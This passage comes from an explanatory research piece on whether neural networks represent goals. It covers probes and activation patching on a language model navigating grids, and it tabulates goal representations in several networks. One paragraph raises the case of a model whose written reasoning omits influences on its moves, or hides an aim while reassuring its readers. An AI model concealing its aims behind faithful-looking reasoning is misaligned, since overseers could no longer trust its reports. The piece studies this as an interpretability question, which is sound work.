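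The decoded maps also helped explain some mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded grid did.

The attempts to change the model's behaviour were less successful. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid, recorded the model's activity on that copy, and patched it into the original run. Patching a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 attempts, while patching all layers always changed it. But replacing all the activity for the text of the grid is much like giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal which part of the activity represents the goal. In the maze network, changing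 one number was often enough to change the network's behaviour.

The model may spread the goal's location over many layers, or it may use information other than what the probes read. Either way, there is good evidence that probes can decode a goal location from this model, but little evidence about how the model uses it. Since the instruction was always to reach the goal square, the experiments didn't test whether the model represents its aim separately from the square's position.

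### Goals written out in reasoning

A language model may also write down what it is trying to do. If it writes "I need the key to open the door", that is some evidence of a goal. But as with decoded information, we also need to know whether the text affects the model's choice of move.

Some of Arghal and colleagues' results suggest that the model's reasoning helps determine its next move. Their middle-sized decoder predicted the move in 42% of cases before the reasoning and 66% afterwards. If the model had already chosen its move and then written a justification, we might expect the decoder to predict it about as well beforehand. By the end of the reasoning, the model also assigned its chosen move a probability close to 1.

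At the same time, the map became harder to read. The probes' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the decoder predicted five or more moves ahead less accurately than it had before the reasoning. The model may use the map less once it has worked out what to do next. The best place to look for a goal may therefore change while the model is reasoning, and a goal could exist in the text when researchers can't find it in the model's activity.

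Written reasoning can also show that a model isn't considering much. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid, the model kept retracing its steps and heading toward known dead ends. Its text was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned where it had already been. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, behaved and reasoned in much the same way. In these trials, the text matched the behaviour fairly well.

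The useless keys would be a harder test. If the model wrote only about reaching the goal square while its moves drifted toward the key, its text would be true but incomplete. Readers who relied on it would predict most moves correctly but miss the key's influence. An aim that a system had reason to hide would be more serious, because good behaviour and reassuring text could both serve that aim.

Researchers can test a written goal by editing it. They could stop the model halfway through its reasoning, change "reach the goal square" to "reach the key", and let it continue. If it then took the best route to the key on grids it had never seen, the sentence would be functioning as a represented goal for the system as a whole. If it still headed for the goal square, the aim would have to come from somewhere else, such as the original instruction, which is still in its input. To separate the effects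 of the instruction and the written goal, the researchers would also need trials that changed only the instruction.

### Comparing the cases

These studies differ a lot in what they could have found, because only the language model's training included many kinds of goals.

| Network | What varied in training | What the network represents | What edits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agents | Positions of walls, boxes and targets | Target locations and planned paths | The route to the same result |
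| Maze network | Maze layouts, with cheese always near the top right | Location of the cheese | The destination, but not equally well everywhere |
| Chess network | Positions, with winning always the aim | Later moves, sometimes in several lines | The probability of the best first move |
| Language model on a grid | Many kinds of text and task | A rough map, the goal's location and some upcoming moves | The next move, but only with edits to all layers |

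The evidence for planning is strongest in the Sokoban agents, and the evidence that a marked location guides behaviour is strongest in the maze network. None of the edits shows a network switching from one goal to another while keeping the same map. Three of the four networks had little use for a state that would allow this, so their results provide little evidence about what training on many goals would produce.

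### The same network with few goals and with many

A direct test would train copies of one network on different numbers of goals. Suppose every maze contains the same 20 objects in random places, including a lamp and a bell. One copy only ever has to find the lamp or the bell, while another has to find whichever of the 20 it is assigned. They train on the same mazes for the same number of steps. Since the first copy gets ten times as much practice with each goal, a third copy should train on the lamp and the bell for only a tenth as long.

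The instruction should appear only at the start, so that the network has to remember it. The networks should also be too small to store a separate route for every combination of goal and maze. The researchers should hold some of these combinations out of training, for instance by never asking for the lamp in mazes with a locked door.

After training, the researchers would look for the activity that differs when the instruction is "lamp" instead of "bell", with everything else the same. They would copy it from a network looking for the lamp into one that is halfway to the bell in a different maze. If the activity is a separable goal state, the second network should turn round and take the best route to the lamp in its own maze, while its information about where the objects are should stay the same. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect.

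They would also edit the network's marker for the lamp's location, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. This should change the route when the network is looking for the lamp but not when it is looking for the bell. Researchers couldn't run this test on the maze network because it had only one object to find. Following Abel and Ho's point that goals combine, the researchers could also insert the states for both objects and see whether the network plans a sensible route that visits both.

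The comparison must use the lamp and the bell, since all three networks trained on them. If a greater variety of goals favours represented goals, the copied state should work more reliably in the network that trained on all 20, especially in the combinations the researchers held back. If it works equally well in all three, having two goals to switch between may be enough to favour represented goals. If the networks find the right object in new combinations but no copied state ever redirects them, that would support Belrose and Pope, who reject the idea of a goal slot, because it would mean that a network can be flexible about its goals without keeping them in a separate part.
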